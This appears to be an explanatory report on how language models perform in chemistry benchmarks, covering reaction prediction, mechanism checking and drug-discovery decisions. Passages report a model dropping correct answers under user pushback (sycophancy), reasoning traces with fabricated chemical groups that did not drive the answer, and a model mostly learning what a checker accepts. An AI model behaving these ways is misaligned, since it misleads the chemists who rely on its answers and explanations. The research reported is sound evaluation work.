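| Accuracy on the test reactions | 8B model | 27B model |
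|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| After stage one | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| After stage two | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| After stage three | 42.8% | 79.6% |

The 27B model outperformed its teacher in the first stage, and its small gains after that are within the noise. By then it was answering the training questions correctly in 86% of its attempts, so further training on its own answers could improve it only slightly.

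Not all of the model's improvement from 26.3% to 79.0% came from learning new chemistry. Before training, it finished its reasoning within the limit of 16,384 tokens on only 41% of the questions, and it got 54% of those right. Training on Kimi K3's short explanations taught it to finish within the limit. The model also learned how the dataset records reactions with missing reagents. On reductions, one of the three classes with missing reagents, it scored 65% after stage three, against 41% for Claude Opus 5. Outside those three classes, Claude Opus 5 was still slightly ahead, by 83.4% to 82.2%.

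The 8B model gained more from its own answers, though mostly by becoming more reliable on reactions it could already solve. With nine answers per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 63.8% after stage one to 67.9% after stage three, while the accuracy of a single answer rose by 13 points. A vote among nine stage-one answers was 46.1% accurate, which was higher than the accuracy of a single stage-three answer. On reactions that form rings containing atoms other than carbon, the 8B model stayed at or near zero throughout.

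The third-stage gain also depends on how answers are marked. In 18.5% of its responses, the stage-three model gave an answer without closing the section reserved for its reasoning. The main scores count these answers. Under a stricter rule that ignores them, the model scores 34.5% after stage two and 34.9% after stage three, so the last stage brings no measurable improvement.

### Telling the model it is wrong

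Aneesh and colleagues then challenged the 8B model. After its first answer, they sent a second message that asked for a neutral review, expressed mild doubt, or told the model that it was wrong or right. They sent the same messages whether or not the answer was correct, and ran each condition eight times per reaction. The table shows, for each stage of training, how often a correct first answer became wrong. The last column shows how often the fully trained model corrected a wrong first answer.

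| Second message | Dropped, stage one | Dropped, stage two | Dropped, stage three | Corrected, stage three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Mild doubt | 10.6% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| "An evaluator marked it incorrect" | 26.6% | 19.9% | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| "Your answer is incorrect" | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| "Your answer is correct" | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
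| None (a fresh attempt at the question) | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% | 17.4% |

Told that it was wrong, the model dropped 22% to 32% of its correct answers and rescued only about 6% of its wrong ones. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, d the share of correct answers dropped and r the share of wrong answers corrected, the accuracy after the challenge is

A′ = A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r

In this experiment, A was 41.6% after stage three, so A′ = 0.416 × 0.677 + 0.584 × 0.064 = 31.9%. If the model had still dropped the same share of its correct answers, it would have had to correct 23% of its wrong answers, rather than 6.4%, for A′ to equal A.

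Aneesh and colleagues see this as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with the user. They argue that an ideal model would ignore the message, since it contains no information about the reaction. That is a little harsh, because the model had reason to take the criticism seriously. It could not know that the team sent the same message whatever the answer, and more than half of its first answers were wrong. However, it rarely found a better answer when it did take the criticism seriously.

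After stage three, a fresh attempt with no feedback lost fewer correct answers and fixed nearly three times as many wrong ones. A user who doubts an answer from a model like this does better to ask again in a new conversation than to argue. Taking the most common of nine separate answers raised the model's accuracy to 54.0%.

#### Higher accuracy, weaker resistance

Telling the 8B model it was wrong lowered its accuracy, compared with the neutral review, by 3.7 points after stage one, 4.1 after stage two and 9.2 after stage three. Some increase is unavoidable, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose. Aneesh and colleagues argue that this explains only part of the increase, since the loss also grew as a share of the model's accuracy, from 13% after stage one to 22% after stage three.

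Their comparison leaves out that a more accurate model also has fewer wrong answers to correct. If the stage-three model had abandoned correct answers and corrected wrong ones at the stage-one rates, the challenge would still have lowered its accuracy by about 7.6 points. So most of the increase in this drop since stage one comes from the higher accuracy itself. The model lost resistance more clearly between stages two and three. Stage two had made it harder to talk out of a correct answer, and stage three undid that. At the stage-two rates, the drop after stage three would have been only about 4.8 points instead of 9.2.

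Accuracy and resistance can change differently like this because the training rewarded only accuracy. In all three stages, each example was a single question and answer, with no user objecting. The explanations also rarely included reconsideration. Only 11% of Kimi K3's contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", perhaps because it already had the product or because the team had asked for short explanations in a fixed format. The original 8B model used such phrases in every answer, but after stage one it used them in only 13%.

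Asking the trained model to think longer or to consider alternatives did not help. Asking for alternatives more than doubled how often it used reconsidering phrases after stage one but did not change its accuracy. The model was also at a disadvantage in the challenge test because the Qwen software deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation, leaving the product it had named but not how it had arrived there. Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the model never learned when and how to revise an answer, but they say their results do not establish this. They also do not explain why the third stage in particular made the model easier to sway.

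They challenged only the 8B model, so 22% to 32% is not an estimate for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6-Astra or even the 27B Resonance model. Tests in other subjects suggest that models differ widely in how often they keep a correct answer under challenge. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a correct solution to an engineering problem together with a student's claim that it was wrong. Models stood by the solution in between 46.5% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 98.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) of cases, and their ranking differed considerably from their ranking on solving the problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between skill at probability problems and resistance to a misleading suggestion.

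According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a challenge that contains no information can help a model correct itself if the model is allowed to reason before it replies. The 8B Resonance model normally wrote fewer than 500 tokens despite a limit of 8,192, so it left most of its room for reasoning unused.

### Specialist reaction models

Models built only for reactions have predicted products well for years. Schwaller and colleagues' Molecular Transformer treats the task as translation from the SMILES strings of the starting materials into that of the product. It has 12 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than the smaller Resonance model. On USPTO-480K, a set of about 480,000 patent reactions, it got 90.4% right when the input separated the reagents from the other molecules and 88.6% when it did not. It got 76.2% right without that separation on a larger, less filtered set where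 molecular handedness counts.

Newer specialist models have changed the results only slightly. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (Nguyen, Susanu and colleagues, 2026) lists six, with scores from 83.2% to 90.7% on USPTO-480K. *RxnNano* (2026) reports 94.2% for a compact language model trained on reactions. These scores aren't directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 78.7%, because the specialists were trained on reactions from the same collection and their test inputs include reagents. Specialists like the Molecular Transformer don't explain their predictions or take instructions, so a user can't argue them out of an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

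Their scores drop when the test reactions are less familiar. A patent often describes many variations on one reaction, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues trained a similar translation model on another patent collection in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (2025). The model scored 65% on a random split, 58% when the test reactions came from different documents than the training reactions, and 55% when they came from different authors. The trained Resonance models may benefit from the same overlap, since Liu and colleagues do not report keeping reactions from one patent together when they split the data.

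New types of reaction are harder still. The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which attaches nitrogen to an aromatic ring, dates from 1994. A model trained on patents up to 1996, which included one example, predicted 5.2% of these reactions correctly. Models trained on later patents, with many more examples, got more than 60% right. Nguyen and colleagues removed nearly all ester-forming reactions from their training data, except those that make methyl esters. In one test case, where an anhydride should have given an ester, only their model out of four predicted the right product. The ethyl acetate reaction belongs to the group they removed, so even a textbook reaction can be difficult for a specialist model trained without examples of its type.

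Nguyen and colleagues also found that exact match can be too strict for forward prediction. On 5,000 test reactions for which their model had at least two confident predictions, its first choice matched the recorded product 60.3% of the time, but a language model used as a judge rated 80.7% of the first choices plausible. The judge also rejected about 19% of the recorded products, so its ratings are only a rough guide.

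### Reactions nobody has published

Public patents from before 2017 are probably in the training text of every large model, so a zero-shot score on them may include some recall. *RxnOptBench* (2026) reduces this risk by drawing its questions about reaction conditions from papers first published in 2025, but a model may still have seen them. Private laboratory records are less likely to have been in the training text.

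In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) used unpublished reactions from the automated laboratory of their company, Onepot AI. They collected 80 reactions in each of eight classes, and half of the reactions had worked. They gave twelve models the starting materials, intended product and conditions, including the catalyst, solvent and temperature, and had them predict whether each reaction succeeded. Unlike USPTO-50K, this task provides the product, and it is closer to what a chemist needs to know before starting an experiment.

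Claude Opus 5 was the best model, averaging 65% at low reasoning effort, compared with 50% for guessing. More effort did not help, as it scored 64% at medium and 62% at high. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, averaged 52% at every level. On Suzuki couplings, a common way of joining two carbon atoms, it scored exactly 50% each time, the same score it would get by predicting success for every reaction. Most models outside the Claude family were too optimistic about whether reactions would work, which may be because patents and papers mainly report reactions that worked.

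A simple statistical model trained on the company's own records averaged 76% and beat every language model in seven of the eight classes. It had the advantage of learning from results obtained in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and criteria for success. Still, its score shows that the outcomes were partly predictable from the information given, and that the language models missed much of what was predictable.

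Wang and colleagues also showed the models 95 pairs of Suzuki couplings that differed only in the catalyst, one successful and one not, and asked which catalyst was more likely to work. No model did significantly better than chance. But 95 pairs are too few to reliably distinguish a model that picks the better catalyst 55% of the time from one that guesses.

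## Checking the chemical steps behind an answer

Before running a reaction, a chemist often has only the model's written explanation to judge whether the predicted product is right. But a model can get the product right by recalling it or recognising a familiar pattern, and still write steps that could not happen. Someone who checked only the product would miss the mistake, and the explanation would mislead anyone who used it to choose new conditions.

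### What a program can check

A *reaction mechanism* is the series of small steps, each breaking or forming a few bonds, that turns starting materials into products. Making ethyl acetate from acetic acid and ethanol in sulfuric acid takes five steps.

| Step | Main species afterwards | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid picks up a hydrogen ion | `CC(=[OH+])O` | C₂H₅O₂⁺ |
| Ethanol adds to the carbon | `CC(O)(O)[OH+]CC` | C₄H₁₁O₃⁺ |
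| A hydrogen ion moves between oxygens | `CC(O)([OH2+])OCC` | C₄H₁₁O₃⁺ |
| Water leaves | `CC(=[OH+])OCC` | C₄H₉O₂⁺ |
| The hydrogen ion leaves | `CC(=O)OCC` | C₄H₈O₂ |

A program can check that each intermediate is a possible molecule, with no five-bonded carbons, and that atoms and charge balance from one step to the next. For larger molecules, it can also check that the scaffold stays the same when it should.

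These checks miss some errors. Suppose a model writes that ethanol first loses a hydrogen ion to form ethoxide, `CC[O-]`, which then attacks the acid. The atoms and charges balance and the product is right, but sulfuric acid contains practically no ethoxide. To catch this, a tester has to compare the type of each step with a reference mechanism, or with rules about which steps suit which conditions.

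### Organic mechanisms in oMeBench

In *oMeBench*, Xu and Zhang (2025) collected 196 organic reactions with 858 steps from textbooks and databases. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reactions, and people had to correct 189 of the 196 entries. Four chemistry students, all competition prize-winners, annotated the reactions. Two of them labelled each reaction independently, choosing from 30 kinds of step, and a third settled disagreements.

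Models get the starting materials, the conditions and the product, and have to write the steps in between. A program lines up their steps with the reference, so that one missing step doesn't push all the others out of place. The partial-credit score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ · Tₖ

where wₖ is the weight of reference step k (the weights add up to 1), mₖ is 1 if the model names the right kind of step and 0 if not, and Tₖ is the Tanimoto similarity of the two intermediates, counted as 0 below 0.6. A stricter score accepts only identical intermediates.

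In the Nazarov reaction, for example, acid closes an open-chain ketone into a five-membered ring. The four steps have weights of 0.10, 0.57 (the ring closure), 0.24 and 0.08. A model that gets everything right except the ring-closure intermediate, which has a similarity of 0.7 to the reference, scores 0.83 with partial credit and 0.43 on the strict score. If it gets the intermediate right but calls the ring closure an addition, it scores 0.43 on both. Extra steps with no counterpart in the reference don't lower the score, so a model can insert an impossible step and still get full marks.

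| Model | Valid intermediates | Partial credit | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 51.3% | 77.1% | 47.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 48.2% | 71.6% | 45.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2% | 33.6% | 46.0% | 33.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 29.1% | 51.8% | 26.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 5.0% | 10.1% | 4.2% | 1.6% |

Models improved quickly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. The two best models now almost always write chemically possible molecules, so most of their remaining errors must be wrong intermediates or wrong kinds of step. The chemistry model ChemDFM scored zero, but it produced no valid intermediates, which suggests it couldn't answer in the required format.

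#### Where pathways break

Xu and Zhang classified the errors of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that 35.4% were invalid or inconsistent structures and 20.8% were skipped steps. Scores fell as mechanisms got longer, and models often left out intermediates or rearrangements when there were more than five steps. The score is a weighted average over steps, so extra steps would not lower it if every step were equally hard. Either long mechanisms contain harder steps, or models track the molecule less accurately as the mechanism proceeds.

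In one printed example, a model loses track of the molecule's structure while building a pyrrole, a five-membered ring containing nitrogen. Between the third and fourth steps, the ring grows to six members and the molecule goes from 14 carbons to 15, an error that can be caught just by counting atoms.

The paper's example of a correct product reached by implausible steps is less convincing. In it, a base turns a tosylhydrazone, a compound with two linked nitrogens, into an alkene. The reference mechanism goes through a positively charged carbon. The model instead removed two hydrogen ions and went through a negatively charged carbon, `C=[C-]C1CC1`, which the annotators called nonphysical. But its steps closely follow the Shapiro reaction, a textbook route from tosylhydrazones to alkenes that uses a strong base. The question gave only "Base" as the conditions, which doesn't rule this route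 out. The model's clearest mistake was leaving out a negative charge in its third step.

In another example, the annotators also marked a wrong structure as correct. The required product is `COc1cc(Br)c(OC)cc1(C=O)`, but the model's last structure is `COc1c(OC)c(Br)c(C=O)cc1`, which has the two methoxy groups on neighbouring carbons instead of on opposite sides of the ring. The benchmark's scores don't depend on people reading SMILES correctly, because a program computes them by comparing canonical strings.

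#### Fine-tuning and solved examples

Xu and Zhang also trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 2,508 reactions, which they made by turning known reactions into templates and having Gemini suggest new side groups. Training raised the model's partial-credit score from 4.3% to 20.6%. Putting three similar solved reactions in the untrained model's prompt raised its score further, to 27.0%.

With both training and examples of similar solved reactions, the model scored 30.6%. The paper calls this comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30.5%, but Sonnet was given no examples in that comparison. With examples, Sonnet scored 57.8%.

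Much of the benefit probably comes from the model copying a mechanism from the examples rather than working one out. Randomly chosen examples did not improve GPT-5's score, while similar ones added about 22 points. The examples raised the untrained Qwen3-4B to 32.9% on reactions like those in the training set, but only to 9.2% on the others. Xu and Zhang checked for near-duplicates, but they compared structures rather than mechanisms. The two reactions in their closest pair differ only by one extra group on a ring, so a model could copy the mechanism unchanged.

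Training on written explanations as well as steps did not clearly help. It lowered the score to 17.4% without examples and raised it slightly to 31.0% with examples. Gemini generated the explanations, and at least one incorrectly describes a step as restoring aromaticity in a ring that is not aromatic.

### ChemCoTBench and its second version

*Beyond Chemical QA* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemCoTBench, which breaks chemistry problems into operations such as adding, deleting or substituting part of a molecule. Language models and 13 chemists checked the data. *From Answers to States* describes ChemCoTBench-V2, which adds checks on the intermediate steps. This version has 5,620 questions in 18 tasks, and its developers ran eight models on it in May 2026.

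Each model has to fill in a template. Every step has a fixed name, a short reason in words and an output that a program can read, such as a count, a SMILES string or a reaction type. For N questions, the three scores are

- final answer: L1 = (1/N) Σᵢ M(aᵢ, yᵢ)
- template: L2 = (1/N) Σᵢ (template checks passed / template checks made)
- steps: L3 = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[every step check passed]

M compares the model's answer aᵢ with the correct answer yᵢ using a metric suited to the task, such as exact match or mean absolute error. The template score measures only form, for example whether a required step is missing or a field contradicts the model's own answer.

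The step score has two versions. One uses *internal checks*, which test, without a reference solution, whether a string is valid, whether a ring count agrees with RDKit, and whether atoms balance. The other requires the fields to match those in a stored reference solution. Molecular optimisation, where many answers are acceptable, has no reference solution, and its step score is the average share of five checks passed.

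| Task family | Tasks | Questions | All internal checks passed | All fields match reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure reading | 5 | 1,500 | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Molecule editing | 3 | 900 | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Reactions | 6 | 2,200 | 38.6% | 22.6% |
| Molecular optimisation | 4 | 1,020 | Averaged instead | No reference |

Template scores averaged at least 97% in every family, and the paper stresses that the step scores were far lower. Part of the gap comes from the scoring formulas, because L2 averages the checks while L3 requires all of them to pass.

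#### A correct product with the wrong reaction type

To predict a product, a model fills in the template with the reactive groups, the reaction type, the mechanism, the product and the bond formed. In the paper's worked example, Qwen3.5-Plus passed L1 and L2 because it named the correct product and filled in the template properly. It failed L3 because the reaction type it chose in the second step differed from the reference, an error that a test of final answers alone would have missed.

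Some wrong labels are more serious than others. Calling a reduction an oxidation is a chemical error, but some of the benchmark's reaction classes overlap. Making an ester to protect an alcohol, for example, is both "acylation" and "protection". A wrong label is therefore weaker evidence of bad reasoning than an unbalanced equation.

#### Failures located by step

In the scaffold task, a model writes out a molecule's scaffold, which for aspirin is just the benzene ring. One check tests whether the scaffold the model wrote occurs in the molecule, and the average failure rate was 73.0%. In ring counting, the average failure rate was 67.0% for identifying the ring pattern and 50.4% for the total count. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception on the scaffold task, passing every internal check in 88.7% of questions, while no other model did so in more than 23.7%.

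When models edited a molecule, their errors were mostly in keeping track of its rings and atoms. The ring count was inconsistent in 29.8% of cases when they added a group and 27.6% when they deleted one, and the count of non-hydrogen atoms was inconsistent in about 17%. Substituting a group was harder, with a mismatched product in 32.4% of cases.

The gap between passing internal checks and matching the reference was widest when models ranked three sets of reaction conditions by yield. Internal checks passed 99.4% of the time, but all fields matched the reference in only 11.6% of cases. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an internally consistent ranking of three bases that was exactly the reverse of their measured yields, 37%, 48% and 68%. In their final answers, models picked the best conditions about 35% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so they had little relevant knowledge to reason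 from.

Some of the reference scores look too low. On four of the eleven finer-grained reaction tasks, all eight models scored zero. One of these tasks is predicting the product of the next elementary step, though Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right product 55% of the time. When no model matches the reference on any of 200 questions, the most likely explanation is a fault in the matching rule. Without those four tasks, average agreement on reactions rises from 22.6% to about 35%.

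### Two objectives at once

In the optimisation tasks, a model changes a molecule to improve one or two computed properties. The physicochemical properties are logP (how much more readily a compound dissolves in oil than in water), solubility and QED (a score for drug-likeness). The biological properties are predicted activities against proteins such as the dopamine receptor DRD2 and the enzyme GSK3β.

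According to *From Answers to States*, models met each objective about 71% of the time but met both in only 9.8% of the physicochemical pairs and 6.1% of the biological ones. If success on one objective were independent of success on the other, models would meet both about 50% of the time (0.71 × 0.71). The paper concludes that models can make useful local edits but fail when constraints are coupled.

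Those figures can't all describe the same answers under the same criteria. If 29% of answers miss one objective and 29% miss the other, at most 58% miss at least one, so at least 42% meet both. The paper doesn't define the 71% or include it in a table. The single-objective tasks, averaged here over the eight models, give a more reliable baseline.

| Pair | Success on each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
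|---|---|---|---|
| logP and QED | 82%, 80% | 66% | 15.8% |
| logP and solubility | 82%, 89% | 72% | 0.5% |
| QED and solubility | 80%, 89% | 71% | 13.0% |
| DRD2 and logP | 59%, 82% | 48% | 10.0% |
| DRD2 and solubility | 59%, 89% | 52% | 6.5% |
| GSK3β and logP | 39%, 82% | 32% | 1.8% |

The table also shows that the "biological" pairs never combine two proteins. Each pairs one protein with logP or solubility.

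The 0.5% result for logP and solubility is mostly due to how the question is set up. The benchmark estimates solubility with a formula that includes −0.63 × logP, so raising logP by one unit lowers the estimate by 0.63. Offsetting this through molecular weight alone would mean removing about 102 g/mol, more than a benzene ring. If both properties have to rise, almost any edit that raises one lowers the other.

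QED and solubility don't conflict in this way, yet models met both only 13% of the time. Coupled objectives are therefore probably hard for these models, but the table doesn't show how hard, because the paired tasks use different questions and may set a stricter standard for success. To settle this, the developers would need to report which of the two objectives each paired answer met.

Models described their own edits consistently about 99% of the time, but when asked whether the edit preserved the scaffold, their yes-or-no answers disagreed with RDKit's in 73.0% to 83.2% of cases. Guessing would produce disagreement only about half the time, so the errors must be systematic. One possible reason is that attaching a new ring changes the scaffold by definition, even if the original core is intact.

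### Valid reasoning that differs from the reference

Scoring against a fixed reference can penalise a sound argument that takes another route, as happens with the Shapiro example in oMeBench. *When Single Answer Is Not Enough* makes the same objection to exact-match scoring in retrosynthesis and proposes scoring chemical plausibility instead. Peking University's SUPERChem benchmark aligns a model's free-form reasoning with checkpoints in an expert's solution, without using a template. A valid route that bypassed the checkpoints would presumably still lose marks.

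ChemCoTBench-V2 replies that matching the reference shows only agreement with that reference, not whether other rationales are valid. Three chemists also judged the steps in 300 solutions for the paper. The program agreed with the chemists' majority on 87.4% of steps, nearly as often as the chemists agreed with each other (90.1%). The disagreements were concentrated in optimisation, condition ranking and retrosynthesis, where several routes can be right.

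That is good agreement for a single step, but a solution gets credit on the step score only if every step passes. If disagreements were independent, the program and the chemists would agree on all six steps of a solution only 45% of the time. The disagreements probably cluster in the harder questions, which would raise that figure. Either way, the scores are more reliable for finding common errors than for deciding that a particular solution is wrong.

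A related worry is that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the reference solutions from the answers. (Kimi K3 wrote its explanations for the Resonance models in the same way.) A solution written this way may not resemble how anyone would find the answer. The developers acknowledge this. They finalised the templates before drafting any references, kept only drafts that passed the applicable checks, and inspected or excluded conflicting ones. The drafting could also have favoured models from the same companies, but there is little sign of that. GPT-5.2 did poorly on many tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best step scores on most of them.

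### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model may write flawless steps that played no part in reaching its answer. ChemCoTBench-V2 can't test for this, and its developers say it evaluates the commitments a model makes in the template, not free-form reasoning. Filling in the template also changes what a model does. DeepSeek-V3.2's average success rate on optimisation rose from 15.9% to 31.5% when it was given one.

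In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used RDKit to check the reasoning of small open models for *fabrications*, which are chemical groups that a model mentions in its reasoning but that appear in neither the question, the answer nor the reference. When the chemistry model Chem-R wrote molecules from descriptions, the reasoning for about 31% of its exactly correct answers contained at least one fabrication. In one case, it reasoned about nitrogen atoms and then gave the right molecule, which has no nitrogen. Fabrications were about as common with wrong answers as with right ones.

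The team then altered the reasoning and had the model answer again. On 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly, replacing the names of chemical groups in its reasoning with wrong ones made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while the same kind of change in the question made 41.3% wrong. Chem-R evidently took this information from the question and made little use of what it had written about it in its reasoning.

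Chem-R's reasoning did affect its answers, however. Swapping in the reasoning from a different molecule changed about 30% of correct answers. Where Chem-R had drafted pieces of SMILES, replacing them with a wrong structure caused 11.4% of answers to turn wrong, twice as many as changing the group names did. Li and colleagues compare the reasoning to a scratchpad, in which the rough structures have some effect on the answer but the sentences around them are a poor guide to how the model reached it.

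They also trained Chem-R further, rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning contained no fabrications. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3% with no loss of accuracy. But the new model also wrote out its complete answer during the reasoning in 22% of cases, up from 14%. It may have learned to settle on a molecule first and then describe it accurately, in which case the reasoning would be true but would not have produced the answer. These results have not been shown for the large commercial models.

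Another approach is to build the answer from the steps. In *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026), the model writes its steps as commands, and a program based on the proof checker Lean carries them out on a stored molecule, rejecting any that break the rules. The final molecule is the answer. The model can still skip most of the reasoning, because one of the commands introduces a whole candidate molecule.

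Valid steps did not guarantee correct answers. Li and Bian gave Qwen3.6-27B up to eight chances to revise retrosynthesis attempts that a checking program had rejected. The program eventually accepted 88.2% of them, but only 20.8% matched the recorded starting materials. Between the second and eighth revisions, acceptance rose by 31 points and accuracy by 0.4, so the model was mostly learning what the program would accept. Some of the unmatched answers may be valid alternatives, but that can hardly explain why accuracy barely rose.

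Accepted answers were more often right when the checks covered more of the question. When the task was to write a molecule with given numbers of atoms, 444 of 467 accepted answers were right. When the task was to write the molecule described in a text, the model had to choose which features to check, and only 1,075 of 2,608 accepted answers were right.

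## Predicting properties and choosing compounds

A program can use the molecular graph to check whether a model has added a group to the right atom. The graph alone isn't enough to check how strongly the new compound blocks a protein, how much of it dissolves in water or how fast the liver breaks it down, because these properties also depend on the shape the molecule takes, its surroundings and how someone measured them.

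Aspirin's solubility is a simple case. Its acid group loses a hydrogen ion in all but strongly acidic water, and the charged form dissolves much better. If S₀ is the solubility of the uncharged form, the total solubility is

S = S₀ × (1 + 10^(pH − pKa))

where the pKa, about 3.5 for aspirin, is the pH at which half the molecules have lost the ion. At pH 1.5, as in stomach acid, S is almost equal to S₀. At pH 6.5, as in the small intestine, the formula gives a solubility about a thousand times higher for the same SMILES string. A question about aspirin's solubility has no single right answer unless it states the pH.

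Potency has the same problem. Chemists often report it as an IC₅₀, the concentration of a compound that halves a protein's activity, so a lower value means higher potency. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) describes two public datasets on hERG, a heart muscle channel that a safe drug must not block. One labels compounds as blockers or non-blockers from curated annotations. The other pools IC₅₀ measurements, counts compounds as active at 1 micromolar or less and inactive at 10 micromolar or more, and drops those in between. A compound with an IC₅₀ of 3 micromolar could be a blocker in the first dataset and missing from the second.

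### Activity cliffs

Chemists usually expect similar molecules to behave similarly, and most prediction programs rely on this. *Advances in exploring activity cliffs* (Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath, 2020) defines an exception, the *activity cliff*, as a pair of structurally similar compounds with a large difference in potency against the same target.

*GraphCliff* (2025) gives an example of two compounds that differ at one place, where a CH₂ group in one is a C=O group in the other. Their inhibition constants (Kᵢ, which is also lower for stronger binding) are 4.1 and 127 nanomolar, a 31-fold difference. The energy behind it is small:

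ΔΔG = RT ln(127/4.1) ≈ 2 kcal/mol at 25 °C

That is roughly a fortieth of the energy needed to break a carbon-carbon bond. Because potency depends exponentially on binding energy, losing one good contact with the protein can ruin a compound.

Chemprop, a widely used prediction program, had the weaker compound in its training data and was tested on the stronger one. Its estimate was equivalent to about 19 nanomolar, between the two true values, because it represented the two molecules almost identically. GraphCliff, the model that the paper introduces, predicted 3.9 nanomolar. GraphCliff's developers chose this pair, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence of the model's accuracy.

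Activity cliffs have been hard for machine learning in general. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) tested 24 methods on data for 30 targets, and every method struggled. Some later studies reported high accuracy, but *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles* attributes such results to leakage between training and test data. It puts the accuracy of predictions from structure alone at low to moderate when there is no leakage.

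Predicting where on a molecule activity cliffs will occur is easier than predicting which change to make there. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) used 25 million pairs of closely related molecules to predict which position on a molecule was most prone to cliffs. The model ranked the right position first 53% of the time, against 27% by chance. For predicting which change to make at a position, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome was only 0.27, and it fell to −0.31 on new scaffolds, where the predicted order tended to be backwards. A chemist could use such a model to decide where to start changing a molecule, but would still have to make and test several versions.

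### Why potency alone is a poor guide

Even a perfect potency prediction would not settle which compound to pursue. Suppose a compound reaches a peak concentration P in the blood after a dose, has to stay above a concentration E to work, and has a half-life t½. If its level falls by half in every half-life, it works for

t = t½ × log₂(P/E)

Here are two invented compounds given at the same dose.

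| | Compound A | Compound B |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration needed (E) | 10 nM | 50 nM |
| Peak concentration (P) | 100 nM | 800 nM |
| Half-life | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Time above E | 3.3 hours | 16 hours |

Compound A is five times as potent, but B works for almost five times as long because more of it gets into the blood and the liver removes it more slowly. In a real project, chemists would also consider safety, solubility and how hard each compound is to make. Improving one property often worsens another, as with logP and solubility in ChemCoTBench-V2.

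### MedChemBench

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a test of such decisions, on 20 November 2026. Its 99 problems come from 117 recent papers and patents and involve 761 molecular structures. Each problem is set at some point in a past project and gives the model the target, the team's goal, the compounds made so far and selected results. The later results are hidden from the model and used for grading.

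The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), lists the types of problem.

| Problem type | Problems | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall selection | 48 | Which molecule should go forward |
| Effects of structural changes | 26 | How changing part of a molecule alters its properties |
| Absorption and metabolism | 8 | Whether the molecule reaches its site of action and stays there |
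| Molecular design | 6 | Which structure meets the design requirements |
| Safety | 4 | What harm is likely and how to reduce it |
| Retrosynthesis | 4 | How to make the target molecule |
| Assays | 3 | What a test measures and whether high or low is better |

Within a problem, graders can give credit for the structure of any molecule the model assembles, the scientific explanation, the ranking or selection of compounds, and numerical or categorical predictions. A numerical answer earns full marks if it is exact and half marks if it is double or half the true value. This limits how much one very inaccurate answer can affect the score, unlike the mean absolute error used in ChemDIRT.

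For the paper, OpenAI tested 11 of its models at several levels of reasoning effort and had each answer every problem ten times. For the announcement, it added GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after the paper. At the second-highest effort level, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5%, GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. GPT-6 Luna scored lowest, at 35.0%. More reasoning helped every model in the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 37.4% with no reasoning to 59.8% at the highest level.

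#### An 18-atom ring

In one problem, the model must attach two pieces to a central structure and keep a ring of 18 atoms in the finished molecule. The ring's size depends on where its ends join, so attaching one end three atoms too early would leave a ring of 15.

GPT-6 Astra built the right molecule in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in all ten. According to 日本時事新聞, Sol made a 15-atom ring and Luna split the molecule into two fragments. After such an error, any prediction the model makes about potency or safety is for a different compound from the one the chemist asked about.

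On structures as a whole, GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit, GPT-5.6 Sol 47.3% and GPT-6 Luna 12.4%. This is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can assemble complicated molecules, which earlier models from the same company often failed to do.

#### Compounds 23 and 24

Another problem comes from research on PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers try to block. The model gets structures and earlier results, and has to predict how strongly each of three related compounds blocks PRMT5 inside cells, how easily it crosses a cell barrier, and how fast liver enzymes break it down.

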